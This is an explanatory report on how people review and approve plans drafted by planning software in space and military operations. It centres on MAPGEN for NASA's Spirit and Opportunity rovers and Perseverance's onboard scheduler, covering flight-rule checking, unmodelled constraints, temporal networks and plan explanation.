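# Human review and approval of machine-generated plans in mission operations

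## Machine-generated plans and the people who approve them

A mission plan is a timed list of what a spacecraft, a rover or a military force will do over an hour, a day or a year. For decades people wrote these plans by hand. Since the early 1990s space agencies and armed forces have also used programs to draft them, and in most cases a person still reads, edits and approves the draft before execution. In this report, the program is the planner, the people who work with it are operators, and anyone who inspects a plan before execution is a reviewer, with or without the authority to reject it.

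Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005), in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, wrote that organisations wanted planning programs because planning by large teams of experts was expensive and error-prone, and did not scale to more complicated missions. Organisations had trouble using the programs because fully automatic planning was hard to fit into institutions run by people, for both psychological and technical reasons. After five years of rover operations on Mars, Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009), in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, credited the tools with removing enough drudgery to prevent staff burnout.

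### What a plan contains

A hypothetical rover has five activities to do in one sol (a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth). Each has a start time, a duration and an energy requirement.

| Start | End | Activity | Energy (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | 10:30 | Heat the wheel motors | 120 |
| 10:00 | 10:15 | Photograph a rock beside the rover | 20 |
| 10:30 | 12:00 | Drive 30 metres | 250 |
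| 12:15 | 12:45 | Photograph the new surroundings | 40 |
| 15:40 | 15:55 | Send data to an orbiter passing overhead | 50 |

A constraint is a condition that the plan must satisfy. Here the heating has to finish just before the drive starts, or the motors will cool down again. The first photograph must come before the drive and the second after it, and both must come before the communication pass for scientists to see them that day. The relay satellite's orbit determines the time of the pass, so the team cannot change it.

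Some constraints are flight rules, which are written rules for operating a spacecraft safely. Suppose a flight rule forbids the battery from dropping below 200 watt-hours, and the battery holds 700 in the morning, ignoring any later charge from the solar panels. The five activities use 480 watt-hours, which leaves 220, so the plan is valid with 20 to spare. A third photograph would use another 40 and leave 180, making the plan invalid no matter how good the photograph was.

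A preference, by contrast, is something people want but the plan is still valid without. The geologists might prefer to have the second photograph taken at 13:00, when the light is better. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues, describes a case from NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers. Scientists could require a spectrometer reading to fall between 10:00 and 15:00, but they could not tell the planner that they wanted it as close to noon as possible.

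Slack and missing constraints also matter when reviewing the plan for the invented day. The second photograph has slack because it can start at any time from 12:00 to 15:10 without breaking a constraint, so the table shows only one of many valid plans. The table also leaves out the shadow of the rover's mast, which may fall across the rock at 10:00 and make the photograph useless. If the planner's model doesn't include shadows, the plan still passes every check. The shadow is an unmodelled constraint, a real condition on the plan that is missing from the planner's model.

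### From plan to commands

The rover cannot execute the table directly. An entry such as "Drive 30 metres" has to become a sequence of low-level commands, and several groups of people handle the plan during that conversion.

According to Bresina and colleagues, planning for Spirit and Opportunity began with the downlink, the data the rover had sent back from the previous sol. Engineers and scientists used it to determine the rover's state and surroundings. The scientists then deliberately requested more observations than the rover could carry out, so that no capacity would go unused. Operators combined these requests with engineering needs, such as a heater test, and built a detailed plan. *My first day roving on Mars*, a first-hand account by a new operator on the Opportunity team, describes the job as working out which pictures to take and when, where to drive, and whether there is enough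 power.

The plan then reached an approval gate, a point that a plan cannot pass until named people accept it. For these rovers, the gate was a meeting where the operator presented the finished plan, and scientists and mission specialists criticised it. If all went well, they accepted it, possibly with small changes. The operator had to be able to defend the plan and sign off on its validity.

The commands were written after the approval meeting. Tech Briefs describes the rover software that expands activities into command sequences and tests the sequences for violations of flight and safety rules. The team then validated and packaged the commands and uplinked them to the rover. So the people at the meeting approved a description of the day's activities rather than the commands themselves, and later checks had to catch any error introduced in translating one into the other.

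All this work had a time limit. Bresina and colleagues give 19.5 hours for the ground work in each cycle during the nominal mission, while Mobility Engineering's *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* (2007) gives a turnaround of 18 hours or less.

### Who plans and who approves

Operations teams have divided this work between people and software in three main ways, and the invented rover day looks different under each.

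Traditionally, people write the plan and use software to check it. An operator enters the five activities and the extra third photograph, with a time for each. A program then simulates the day and reports that the battery would end at 180 watt-hours, below the limit of 200. The operator has to work out how to fix the plan. One example of such software is APGEN, a plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rovers. APGEN calculated resource levels by running the plan forward in time and flagged illegal combinations, but it could not determine how to fix them.

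When software drafts a plan for people to edit and approve, the operator supplies the requests and constraints, and the planner chooses the times. The planner may also drop a request, such as a photograph, if there isn't enough energy for it. People then change what they dislike, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the result. MAPGEN, the planner for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers, worked this way, and the Perseverance rover provides a much newer example. Caltech Alumni's *NASA's Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that on 8 and 10 December 2025 Perseverance drove along routes that vision-language models had generated from orbital images and terrain data, a job that JPL's human route planners had traditionally done by hand. Engineers still checked the drive commands before sending them, by running them through a virtual replica of the rover, according to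 JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

The remaining possibility is that people approve limits and software plans within them. Instead of fixing the second photograph at 12:15, the team approves a window from 12:00 to 15:10 and an energy estimate, and the rover's software picks the moment once the drive has ended. Perseverance has worked this way since October 2023, and *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes the system it uses. The reviewer approves a range of possible schedules, and nobody will have read the exact one the rover ends up following.

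The boundaries are blurry. An operator who rewrites most of a generated plan is close to planning by hand, and a team that approves very narrow time windows has more or less approved a fixed schedule.

### Mixed-initiative planning

Engineers call this work mixed-initiative planning when a person and a program both make and change decisions in one plan. The term "mixed-initiative" is older than its use in planning. Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace it to Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and they note that researchers still have no agreed definition. A common definition is that each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to when that contribution is most useful. This definition appears in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays with a contribution by James Allen of the University of Rochester.

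The usual reference on developing mixed-initiative planning systems is a 1996 chapter by Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott. Pegram, St. Amant and Riedl (1999), in *An approach to visual interaction in mixed-initiative planning*, summarise its conditions for effective collaboration. People and programs should each do the work they do best, communicate through suitable representations (in practice, a plan that both can read and change), and be able to take over and hand back authority for parts of the planning. Pegram and colleagues add that users who delegate a task should still be able to guide and review the decisions.

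Much of the early work was aimed at command and logistics. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) built a planning assistant, *TRAINS-95*, for problems that they argued neither human nor computer could manage alone, so the two had to work closely together. Bresina and colleagues placed MAPGEN in the spirit of Burstein and McDermott's idea, except that their program did not actively ask the operator for help. The operator directed how the plan was built and judged its quality, while the program did the tedious parts.

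Mixed-initiative planning is distinct from approval, though the two often occur together. In a paper for the 2005 workshop, Arthur Kirkpatrick, Bistra Dilkina and William Havens of Simon Fraser University gave a tighter definition of mixed-initiative planning, which required that the contributions of user and system be interleaved, differ in kind, and converge on a single solution. Under that definition, a commander who receives a finished plan and says yes or no is a reviewer at an approval gate, but has not taken part in mixed-initiative planning. An operator who moves activities around all morning has, even though they may have no authority to approve anything.

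### Why teams want a person to sign

The most obvious reason for people to review and approve machine-generated plans is that mistakes can be serious and irreversible. Nobody can go and pull a rover out of a sand trap or take back a strike on the wrong target. Kirkpatrick and colleagues list "high stakes" among the properties of a planning problem that should shape the software, and they conclude that high-stakes plans need close scrutiny and final human approval before anyone carries them out.

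Distance makes the mistake harder to stop. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, an account by Anthropic, whose model drew the December 2025 routes. Suppose the invented rover's wheels start to slip at 10:40. Even with a permanent radio link, the team would hear of it at 11:00, and a command to stop would arrive at 11:20. With only the scheduled pass, they would hear at about 16:00, four hours after the drive was due to end. People therefore have to do any checking before the uplink. The same delay is an argument for letting the rover adjust its own schedule, since it has measurements that the team on Earth does not. Delay matters less for military headquarters, which can often recall an order.

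*Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, a paper on the design of planning software, says that black-box or fully automated solutions are unacceptable in many situations where human responsibility is paramount. Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that an operator who must answer to others for a plan needs software that helps explain it.

Finally, people know things that the model does not contain. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give several reasons for this. The modellers may forget a condition until they see a "solution" that violates it, as with the shadow on the rock. The modelling language may be unable to express a condition, or the condition may be so specific that writing out all its variations would be impractical. For the Mars rovers, Bresina and colleagues judged it infeasible to encode everything that makes a plan good. Their examples include which combination of cut observations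 would hurt the scientists least, and how hard a plan would be to turn into commands.

These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. High stakes and long delays justify a check before the uplink, but a simulator can also provide one. Accountability requires a human name on the plan, but a person can sign a plan without understanding it. Only the argument from missing knowledge implies that people will find errors that software cannot, and it holds only if reviewers can read the plan well enough to notice what is wrong with it. How often they do is an empirical question. Kirkpatrick and colleagues themselves refer to the "considerable mixed-initiative folklore" about incomplete models, and much of the evidence can fairly be described as folklore.

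### The main cases and what to ask of them

The best-documented cases span more than thirty years:

- **Hubble Space Telescope (from 1990):** SPIKE, a scheduling program, helps staff to place observations in the year and in the week.
- **Air tasking orders (from the 1990s):** military staffs use software to prepare the daily orders that assign aircraft, targets and support in an air campaign.
- **Military courses of action (1990s and 2000s):** programs generate candidate ways to carry out a mission, and officers compare them before a commander chooses.
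- **Deep Space 1 (1999):** a planner ran on board a spacecraft for about two days.
- **Earth Observing-1 (from the early 2000s):** an onboard planner went from experiment to routine use that lasted more than twelve years.
- **Spirit and Opportunity (from 2004):** operators used MAPGEN to build daily plans, and after more than two years, as Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, report, they were still doing so.
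- **Mars Express (from 2005):** MEXAR2 proposes when the European orbiter should send its stored data to Earth.
- **Perseverance (from October 2023):** the rover schedules its own activities within limits that people have approved.

For each of them, we would like to know what review caught, what it missed, and how well it worked as plans grew. Growth matters because activities interact. The five activities of the invented day form 10 pairs, and a patient reviewer can think about every pair. Fifty activities form 1,225 pairs, and 2,000 form almost two million. Most pairs do not interact, but the reviewer does not know beforehand which ones do.

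The records document catches much better than misses. When a scientist at an approval meeting points out the shadow, the operator moves the photograph, and the change appears in the minutes or the next version of the plan. If nobody notices, the rover returns a dark picture, which the team may put down to bad luck or never compare with the picture they could have had. A valid but mediocre plan leaves even less evidence, because nobody has seen the better one. Misses are mostly recorded when something fails badly enough for people to investigate.

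The number of plans that reviewers correct is hard to interpret without knowing how many needed correction. Correcting 40 plans in a year is excellent if 42 needed it and poor if 400 did, but an operations log records only the 40 corrections.

Publication biases the record in the same direction. The people who describe a planning system are often the people who built it, as with Bresina and colleagues, although they devote much of their paper to MAPGEN's shortcomings. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that most evaluations of mixed-initiative systems had set out to demonstrate that such systems can be advantageous. They quote one team that aimed to show that "some people can guide search, not that most people can". They also complained that the field had no clear metrics of progress and no standard protocol for evaluating new systems, which made even honest results hard to compare. An experimenter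 can avoid part of the difficulty by planting known errors in a plan and counting how many the reviewers find. This supplies the missing total of errors, but only for an artificial task and for reviewers who are not risking a real spacecraft.

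## Deciding which rules the planner holds and which the reviewers check

Before a planner can draft a plan, engineers have to decide which conditions to write into its model. They can also put conditions into a separate program that checks finished plans, or leave them to people. Any condition they don't assign to one of the three goes unchecked. On the invented rover day, the planner could enforce the rule that the motors must be warm before the drive, a checker could test the battery limit, and a scientist could watch for the mast's shadow.

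The choice also affects the planner's brittleness, which is its tendency to produce bad plans, without warning, in situations its model does not cover.

### Three kinds of constraint on Spirit and Opportunity

According to Bresina and colleagues, MAPGEN's constraints came from the standing model, the scientists' requests for the day, and the planner's own decisions.

Model constraints applied to every plan. Some defined the smaller steps that made up a large activity and where those steps had to fall within it. Others were flight rules that prohibited two activities from overlapping, such as moving the arm and driving the rover.

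Daily constraints captured what the scientists intended for a particular sol. For example, several measurements of how much light the atmosphere blocks might have to be at least 30 minutes apart, or two readings might have to fall within ten minutes of each other. These relations could vary in unforeseen ways, so operators entered them each day in a separate program, the Constraint Editor.

Bresina and colleagues call the planner's own ordering choices "expedient" constraints. The planner needs them because of how it represents time. MAPGEN used a simple temporal network, in which every constraint has the form a ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ b, meaning that the gap between two moments has a minimum and a maximum. A program can quickly test whether a large set of such constraints is consistent. "The heating ends before the drive starts" fits this form. The ban on moving the arm during a drive does not, because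 it requires that either the arm work ends before the drive starts or the drive ends before the arm work starts, and the form cannot express an "or". The planner therefore picks one of the two orders, somewhat arbitrarily, and enforces it from then on.

A reviewer who cannot tell the planner's ordering choice from a flight rule may defend an arbitrary decision as if safety depended on it. Suppose the planner has put the arm work after the drive and a scientist wants it before. The flight rule allows the change, but the planner's earlier choice prevents it. MAPGEN had a "super-move" command that temporarily lifted such choices so that operators could swap the two activities.

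### What the team could not encode

Deciding what makes a valid plan good was harder. Scientists requested more than the rover could do, so every plan had to leave some requests out. Giving each request a priority number works well only if the values of the observations simply add up. Often they don't. For example, two photographs that together give a stereo view may be worth little apart. Asking scientists to rank every combination in advance is impractical, because twenty requests have more than a million subsets.

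Resource limits also don't distinguish better plans from worse ones. Two plans can both keep the battery above its minimum charge, though one stays just above it all afternoon and the other dips close to it once, briefly. Operators might also want the battery well charged at the end of the plan, but MAPGEN could not take that preference into account. It also could not estimate how much work a plan would create for the people who wrote the commands. A plan that splits imaging and arm work into many short pieces may satisfy every constraint and still take hours to convert into commands.

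Bresina and colleagues found that MAPGEN's fully automatic plans came close to the maximum number of observations but were often worse on qualities the model omitted.

Preferences about time look easier to encode, and the MAPGEN team later extended the Constraint Editor to accept them. But the planner then has to combine many preferences into one score for the whole plan. It could score a plan by the preference it satisfies least, or by how well it satisfies all of them in total. These methods can rank plans differently, for example when one plan puts the spectrometer reading exactly at noon but bunches the atmospheric images together, and another compromises on both. Whoever picks the method therefore makes a scientific judgement that applies to every future plan.

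A mission may decide not to use a planner capability that engineers have already built. Perseverance's onboard planner, for example, can accept a preferred time for an activity. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, lists this among several capabilities that the mission has left switched off and does not intend to use, because they were not useful enough to operators to justify the work of testing and supporting them.

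### Sixty flight rules out of eight hundred

When Perseverance landed in February 2021, software checked about 60 of its roughly 800 flight rules. In their talk *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) describe the checking at that time as "heavily manual, every team for themselves" and say that some of the rules were hastily written. They give no later count.

People had to check the remaining 740 or so rules. At 30 seconds each, one person would need more than six hours, and the mission was aiming for a five-hour planning day. The work was possible because the rules were split among the teams and many did not apply to a given day's plan, though someone still had to recognise which ones did.

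JPL's *FRESH*, the documentation for a flight-rule checker, explains why often only part of a rule is easy to automate. Many flight rules record faults that engineers found during development and did not fully fix, or odd behaviour that they decided to accept. A typical rule has the form "do not send command X in condition Y". Software can search thousands of commands for X, a task people do badly. But condition Y may be open-ended, and checking it then requires complicated code, even though a person can often judge it at once. For example, an operator knows whether the spacecraft is in safe mode today or whether something strange happened this morning.

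A checker can discard every rule whose command does not appear in the day's load and pass the rest to people. JPL says 20 to 50 rules often remain. This is a general figure for its missions, and Perseverance's version of the checker is only a prototype, so we can't infer from that figure how many rules Perseverance's reviewers now handle.

This division works only if people know which rules are theirs to check. *Command Errors* argues that a check needs a third possible result besides pass and fail, for cases where the software has found the command but could not test the condition. JPL's *Tower*, a framework for rule checks that engineers first wrote for Perseverance and Curiosity, goes further by reporting every rule in the mission's dictionary, whether or not the software checked it. If a check crashes, responsibility for the rule returns to the operator. Without a full list, a reviewer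 could easily assume that a rule missing from the report had passed.

### What a gap in the model looks like

If the planner's model lacks a rule, the planner can schedule an activity at a time when it should not run. Reviewers can see the mistake only if the display shows the conflict. If the model lacks the ban on moving the arm during a drive, the two activities overlap on the timeline and an experienced operator will probably object. The timeline does not show the mast's shadow, so a photograph the shadow will spoil looks the same as a good one. Perseverance's ground model at one point contained errors about which activities could run in parallel, and Waldram lists them among the causes of the mission's anomaly reports.

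Wrong numbers are harder for reviewers to spot, because a 60-minute heating period looks reasonable whether the motors need 50 minutes or 90. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone et al., 2025) reports eight occasions between sols 142 and 777 when an activity failed because the hardware was still too cold at the predicted end of its warm-up. On sol 1250, warming part of the arm took nearly 30 minutes longer than the calibrated models or any earlier experience on Mars suggested. No reviewer could have caught that error, because the reviewers' experience agreed with the model. By then the rover was scheduling its own activities, so it waited for the arm to warm up and then continued.

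The Perseverance team uses "brittle" for a related problem with heating times. If the model predicts too much heating, the rover wastes energy. A long warm-up can also delay an activity until it no longer fits its allowed window, and the rover then drops it, even though it looked safely planned to the reviewer. To address this, the team inserted an artificial activity, which Hazelrig and colleagues compare to a shock absorber, that makes the rover wake and start heating earlier.

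An over-cautious resource model produces valid plans that schedule less than the rover could do. The reviewer sees a predicted battery level at its limit, which seems to justify a shorter drive or a missing observation. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) notes that operators have long relied on conservative models to predict a rover's resource use. This caution is reasonable because an empty battery is much worse than a short drive. But Curiosity's activities finished in 28% less time than predicted, on average, according to figures cited in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020).

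Verma and colleagues compared a year of battery predictions for Perseverance with the battery's actual charge. The ground model regularly predicted that the charge would fall to the lowest tolerated value, but the lowest charge in flight was more than 12% higher, a difference equal to the energy for over 200 metres of driving. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, only one ended with the battery below 80%, and 35 ended above 90%. About 5% of the output of the rover's nuclear generator was wasted that year, more than twice what the rover used for all its driving. Inspecting plans one at a time could not have revealed this, because the pattern appears only when comparing many predictions with telemetry. Three different power models were in use, and the team had still not reconciled them by March 2025. Operators partly work around the low predictions by marking some activities as optional. The ground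 model leaves these out of its energy account, and the rover usually has enough energy to do them.

A plan can pass every check and still violate a preference nobody stated. If a scientist wants a spectrometer reading near noon but hasn't said so, only that scientist will mind when the plan schedules it at 10:00. Perseverance's planner is prone to violating such preferences because it starts most activities as early as their windows allow, even when waiting would save energy. Hazelrig and colleagues say that operators generally know what they want, and that the difficulty is getting them to state it up front.

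Hardware can also stop matching the model after years of good plans. Perseverance had driven more than 20 km before its steering motors began to stall against half-buried rocks. The stalls exposed a weakness in the braking. Two motors shared a control channel, so a brake could slam shut on a motor that was still turning too fast. Engineers allow each of these motors five such events over the mission, and one motor had three within 156 sols. A plan with the usual turns looked to a reviewer just like the plans that had worked before. After the first stalls, the team decided to avoid turning on the spot in that terrain. People can apply a rule like that at the next planning meeting, long before anyone could encode and test it.

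It is hard to say which of these gaps does the most damage. From October 2023 to early 2025 the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of them connected with the new planning system. Far more of those 25 concerned problems caught on the ground than problems on the rover. Waldram attributes three and a half cases to flaws in the heating constraints, one and a half to flight software and one to a ground process. The heating data still needed manual review, which Waldram calls prone to operator error. But teams file anomaly reports when something goes wrong, so the reports rarely cover wasted energy or badly timed observations.

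### Missing rules and missing activities

Agrawal and colleagues claim that when a scheduler puts an activity in an invalid place, users can usually infer the missing constraint from the schedule, but that finding out why the scheduler left an activity out can be harder. They make this claim to motivate a tool and do not report testing the claim.

It can be hard to tell why a planner left an activity out. When MAPGEN could not fit an activity in, it could produce a minimal set of conflicting constraints. During planning, however, that set sometimes contained hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it. Perseverance's planner places activities in order of priority and, within one run, never moves one it has already placed. A photograph can therefore be left out because of an activity placed dozens of steps earlier.

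A missing constraint may well be easier to diagnose than an omitted activity, but only once somebody has noticed that the placement is wrong. Someone who sees a drive and arm work overlapping can name the missing rule immediately, but someone who sees a plausible 60-minute warm-up has no reason to look for an error. An omitted activity is obvious because the scientists who asked for it will want to know where it went. Missing constraints may well be more likely to get through review as a result.

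Software has also made it easier to explain why an activity was left out of a plan. Crosscheck, the tool that Agrawal and colleagues describe, finds the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity no longer fits. It reruns the scheduler on part of the list, halving the range each time, so 64 steps take about six runs. Then it compares the times that each type of constraint permits. Suppose a photograph must start between 12:00 and 13:00 and must follow a drive that ends at 13:10. Each condition can be met alone, but no start time meets both, so Crosscheck reports the pair. The largest conflicting set in realistic plans had three members. Energy shortages seldom have a single cause, so for those the tool lists the earlier activities that used the most energy.

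In weekly test sessions, users could usually work out what to change from the tool's notes alone, though Agrawal and colleagues give no numbers. The explanations depend on the planner's model, which can be wrong. "Not enough energy" can correctly explain why the planner dropped a drive even if the real battery would have had plenty.

### What it costs to encode a rule

Suppose a rule takes E minutes to encode and test, h minutes per planning cycle to check by hand, and m minutes per cycle to maintain in software. Encoding it saves labour after E / (h − m) cycles. If encoding and testing take 40 hours, the hand check ten minutes and maintenance one minute, that is 267 cycles. Perseverance completed 257 planning cycles with its new system in its first sixteen months or so, so the team would recover the time spent encoding the rule in roughly that period. If the hand check took only two minutes,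 recovering that time would take 2,400 cycles, or more than twelve years.

Timing matters as well as labour, because ten minutes of work in the planning shift may hold up several teams, while an hour of programming in the office delays no one. If breaking a rule could destroy an instrument, encoding it may be worthwhile even if that never saves as much labour as it takes. But constraints also make work for the people who use them. *Simple Planner on Mars2020: Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perseverance's flight software supports more complex constraints than the planning tools offer to operators. It adds that more capabilities do not always make better software, because the mental load on operators also matters. Hazelrig and colleagues found that simple planning concepts took a seminar to teach, and that complex ones also needed extra software.

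Sometimes a team can avoid the choice by restricting what the rover does. Heating the wheels for a drive is much easier to model if the team agrees never to drive blind at midnight. Hazelrig and colleagues call such restrictions "cheat codes". They rule out some possible plans, but the planner and the reviewers have fewer situations to handle correctly.

Mistakes also last longer in software. A reviewer who forgets a rule once may remember it the next time, but an error in the planner's list of activities that can run in parallel allows the same bad overlap in every plan until somebody finds it.

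## Building a rover's plan in pieces an operator can explain

MAPGEN could build a complete plan for Spirit or Opportunity from a single command, with nearly as many observations as the rover could carry out. Operators rarely used that command. They had to defend the plan at the approval meeting, which was much easier if they had built it a few activities at a time and knew why each one was where it was. MAPGEN supported this incremental approach well, but it gave poor explanations of why the next activity would not fit.

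### A plan editor joined to a constraint engine

The mission required MAPGEN's developers to keep APGEN, JPL's existing plan editor, as the interface for operators. APGEN stored a list of activities, each at a fixed time. It could break an activity into smaller steps, but it could not record relations between activities. So if an operator moved a photograph to a new time in APGEN alone, the camera's heating period stayed at its old time.

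EUROPA, a planning framework that NASA's Ames Research Center had developed, supplied the missing part. It treats the start and end of an activity as unknowns connected by constraints. Bresina and colleagues give the example of a camera heater that runs from 8:00 to 8:25. EUROPA represents this as a start time and an end time 25 minutes later, with the 8:00 start as a separate condition that can be dropped. Without that condition, the plan covers every timetable in which the heater runs for 25 minutes and all the other constraints hold. Engineers call this a flexible plan.

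APGEN and EUROPA each kept their own copy of the plan, and a synchroniser carried changes in both directions. An operator could therefore drag an activity along APGEN's timeline while EUROPA calculated what else had to move.

*MAPGEN*, a short description of the system by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, shows how enforcing time limits while the operator edits a plan differs from checking the plan afterwards. Suppose the rover must take a picture between 10:10 and 10:30. A checker lets the operator move the picture to 11:00 and then gives a warning, whereas MAPGEN doesn't let the operator move it past 10:30.

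Operators entered the scientists' constraints for the day in a separate program, the Constraint Editor, because APGEN's screens had no convenient place for them. The model already contained general rules, such as requiring the rover's computer to be on during any drive. Operators used the Constraint Editor to add conditions on a particular drive, such as reaching a certain big rock by 13:30.

A window called the hopper held requests that were not yet in the plan. Operators could also move an activity from the plan back to the hopper. Since the scientists asked for more than the rover could do, some requests would normally remain there when the plan was finished.

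A plan contained between high hundreds and low thousands of low-level activities because each request expanded into many small steps. Even an operator who knew every request could not check all the steps by eye.

### How the program keeps times consistent

EUROPA stored a plan's timing as minimum and maximum gaps between moments, using the simple temporal network described earlier. The program works out what these constraints imply together, as a small example shows.

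A camera needs 30 minutes of heating. The heating has to start between 8:30 and 9:10. The camera has to start between 9:20 and 9:40, and no more than five minutes after the heating ends, or it will have cooled down again. Let H be the start of the heating, E its end and C the start of the camera activity, all in minutes after 8:00. The constraints are:

- 30 ≤ H ≤ 70
- E − H = 30
- 0 ≤ C − E ≤ 5
- 80 ≤ C ≤ 100

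The heater can't start at 8:30, even though the first line allows it. The heating would end at 9:00, and the camera would have to start by 9:05, 15 minutes before its window opens. Adding the second and third lines gives 30 ≤ C − H ≤ 35. C is at least 80, so H must be at least 80 − 35 = 45. C is at most 100, so H can be at most 100 − 30 = 70, which we already knew. The window for starting the heating shrinks from 8:30–9:10 to 8:45–9:10, and the camera's window stays the same.

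Programs do this for a whole plan by finding shortest paths. Each moment is a place on a map, with one more place for the reference time, here 8:00. If y can be at most b minutes after x, a one-way road of length b runs from x to y. If y must be at least a minutes after x, a one-way road of length −a runs from y to x. The length of the shortest route from x to y is then the tightest upper limit on y − x that follows from all the constraints together.

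In the example, the rule that the heating cannot start before 8:30 gives a direct road of length −30 from H to 8:00. The route from H to E (30), E to C (5) and C to 8:00 (−80) is shorter, at −45, so the earliest the heating can actually start is 8:45. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method that handles negative lengths, finds the shortest routes quickly enough for a program to recheck a plan while someone edits it.

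After propagation, every time left in a window belongs to at least one complete valid timetable. An operator can pick any one of these times and know that the remaining activities can be arranged around it. But each choice can rule out times in the other windows, so the program has to propagate again after each one. For example, heating can start at 8:45 and the camera can start at 9:40, but not in the same plan, because those times are 55 minutes apart.

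Contradictions appear as loops with a negative total length. Suppose an engineer adds that the heating must start by 8:40. The roads from 8:00 to H (40), to E (30), to C (5) and back to 8:00 (−80) add up to −5, which would mean that 8:00 comes at least five minutes before itself. No timetable can satisfy all four constraints, but removing any one of them breaks the loop. Planning researchers call such a set a minimal nogood, and any explanation of why an activity does not fit is built from such sets.

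The network handled only time, while APGEN's simulation still estimated resource use. Bresina and Morris (2006) point out in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* that limiting the network to time makes conflicts far easier to extract than in constraint problems generally, where finding one can take impractically long.

### Moving one activity without upsetting the others

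A flexible plan allows many timetables, but an operator needs to see a single one. If MAPGEN had displayed an arbitrary valid timetable after each edit, activities could have moved around the screen for no apparent reason. Its developers therefore made the program keep each new timetable as close as possible to the one the operator had last seen, an approach they call minimal perturbation.

The method uses a reference schedule, a list of desired times that need not be valid. At the start of planning, MAPGEN created the first reference schedule by solving a simplified problem that included the scientists' constraints but no flight rules, keeping activities near their nominal start times. After that, it used the previous displayed plan as the reference. The program set times one by one, choosing the reference time if the constraints allowed it and the nearest permitted time otherwise. It propagated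 the consequences of each choice before setting the next time.

In the example, suppose the plan on screen starts the heating at 8:45 and the camera at 9:20, and the operator drags the camera to 9:30. The heating can now start only between 8:55 and 9:00, so the program moves it from 8:45 to 8:55, the nearest time that works. If the operator then drags the camera back to 9:27, the heating can start anywhere from 8:52 to 8:57, so it stays at 8:55.

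Dragging an activity in this way was a constrained move, in which MAPGEN kept the activity within its permitted window and adjusted any dependent activities once the operator let go. An operator who had settled the morning's observations with the scientists could therefore work on the afternoon without MAPGEN needlessly rearranging the morning. Operators could also pin an activity to its time so that it did not move. They mostly pinned engineering activities such as communication passes, but also used pins to fine-tune science observations.

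The constrained move preserved the planner's ordering choices as well as the real constraints. If the planner had put arm work after a drive, dragging the drive to a later time pushed the arm work later too, and the operator needed the super-move to swap them.

Minimal perturbation also let operators sketch a plan. They could arrange activities in the hopper at roughly the times they wanted, then use MAPGEN to turn the arrangement into a valid plan. The program changed those times only where it had to.

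### Three ways to ask for a plan

MAPGEN offered three main planning commands, which gave the operator different amounts of control.

| Command | What the operator decides | What the program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | The requests, constraints and priorities | Which requests to include and when to do each one |
| Plan selected | Which requests to add next | Where they fit among the activities already in the plan |
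| Place selected | One request and its approximate time | The nearest workable time it can find |

All three used a backtracking search. When two activities could not overlap, the program chose an order for them and continued, then returned to try the other order if it reached a dead end. An exhaustive search can take far too long for an operator who needs an answer quickly, because thirty either/or choices already allow more than a billion combinations.

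MAPGEN got around this by rejecting some requested activities, which its developers call goal rejection. The program limited its search for a place for each activity according to the activity's priority. If it reached the limit without finding a place, it rejected the activity and went on. A rejected activity might still have fit in some arrangement that the program had not tried. An operator who told a scientist "there was no room for your photograph" could therefore have been wrong, even with a correct model.

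Even with this shortcut, "plan all" left out few observations that could have fitted. But Bresina and colleagues say that its plans lacked an intuitive structure, so operators struggled to explain them at the approval meeting. In earlier user tests, operators had found a plan that the program built in one go too hard to analyse in the time available.

In the invented rover day, an operator who builds the plan in pieces might pin the communication pass first, then add the drive with its heating, and then the two photographs. If a scientist asks why the photograph of the rock is at 10:00, the operator remembers that it had to come before the drive, which was already in place. The scientist can then object that the mast's shadow will cover the rock at 10:00 and ask whether the drive could start later. An operator who receives all five activities at once has to work out the reason from the finished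 timetable, which is manageable with five activities but very hard with several hundred.

"Plan selected" therefore became the usual command. It also gave the operator a complete, valid plan at almost any moment, so they could stop adding to it when time ran out. "Place selected" was useful when the operator already knew roughly where an observation belonged.

According to Bresina and colleagues, using "plan selected" repeatedly gave results similar to "plan all", which suggests that operators lost little by working in pieces. However, Bresina and colleagues do not report how often operators used each command or how many observations each method fitted into the same sol. The evidence is the developers' own observation of the mission, and nobody seems to have compared the two methods in an experiment.

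It is also unclear how much the need to explain the plan contributed to the low use of "plan all". The plans it produced were often worse on qualities that the model left out, which is a good reason to avoid the command even if nobody ever asks a question. Better preferences in the model might have fixed the quality problem, but an operator still would not have known why the planner had put the arm work before the drive, so I expect the approval meeting would have remained an obstacle.

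### When the next piece does not fit

The drawback of building a plan in pieces was that each addition had to fit around decisions the planner had already made, some of them arbitrary, and an early choice could block a later request. Operators then wanted to know what was blocking the request. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson from their observations, especially explanations of why MAPGEN could not insert an activity or move it further.

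MAPGEN could extract a minimal nogood, which operators found useful when editing constraints. During planning, however, the nogood was too long to read, partly because MAPGEN built the plan piece by piece. When an operator added an activity, its constraints often conflicted with ordering choices that MAPGEN had made before those constraints applied. Those choices frequently concerned small steps deep inside larger activities, so the nogood also included the links between each activity and its steps.

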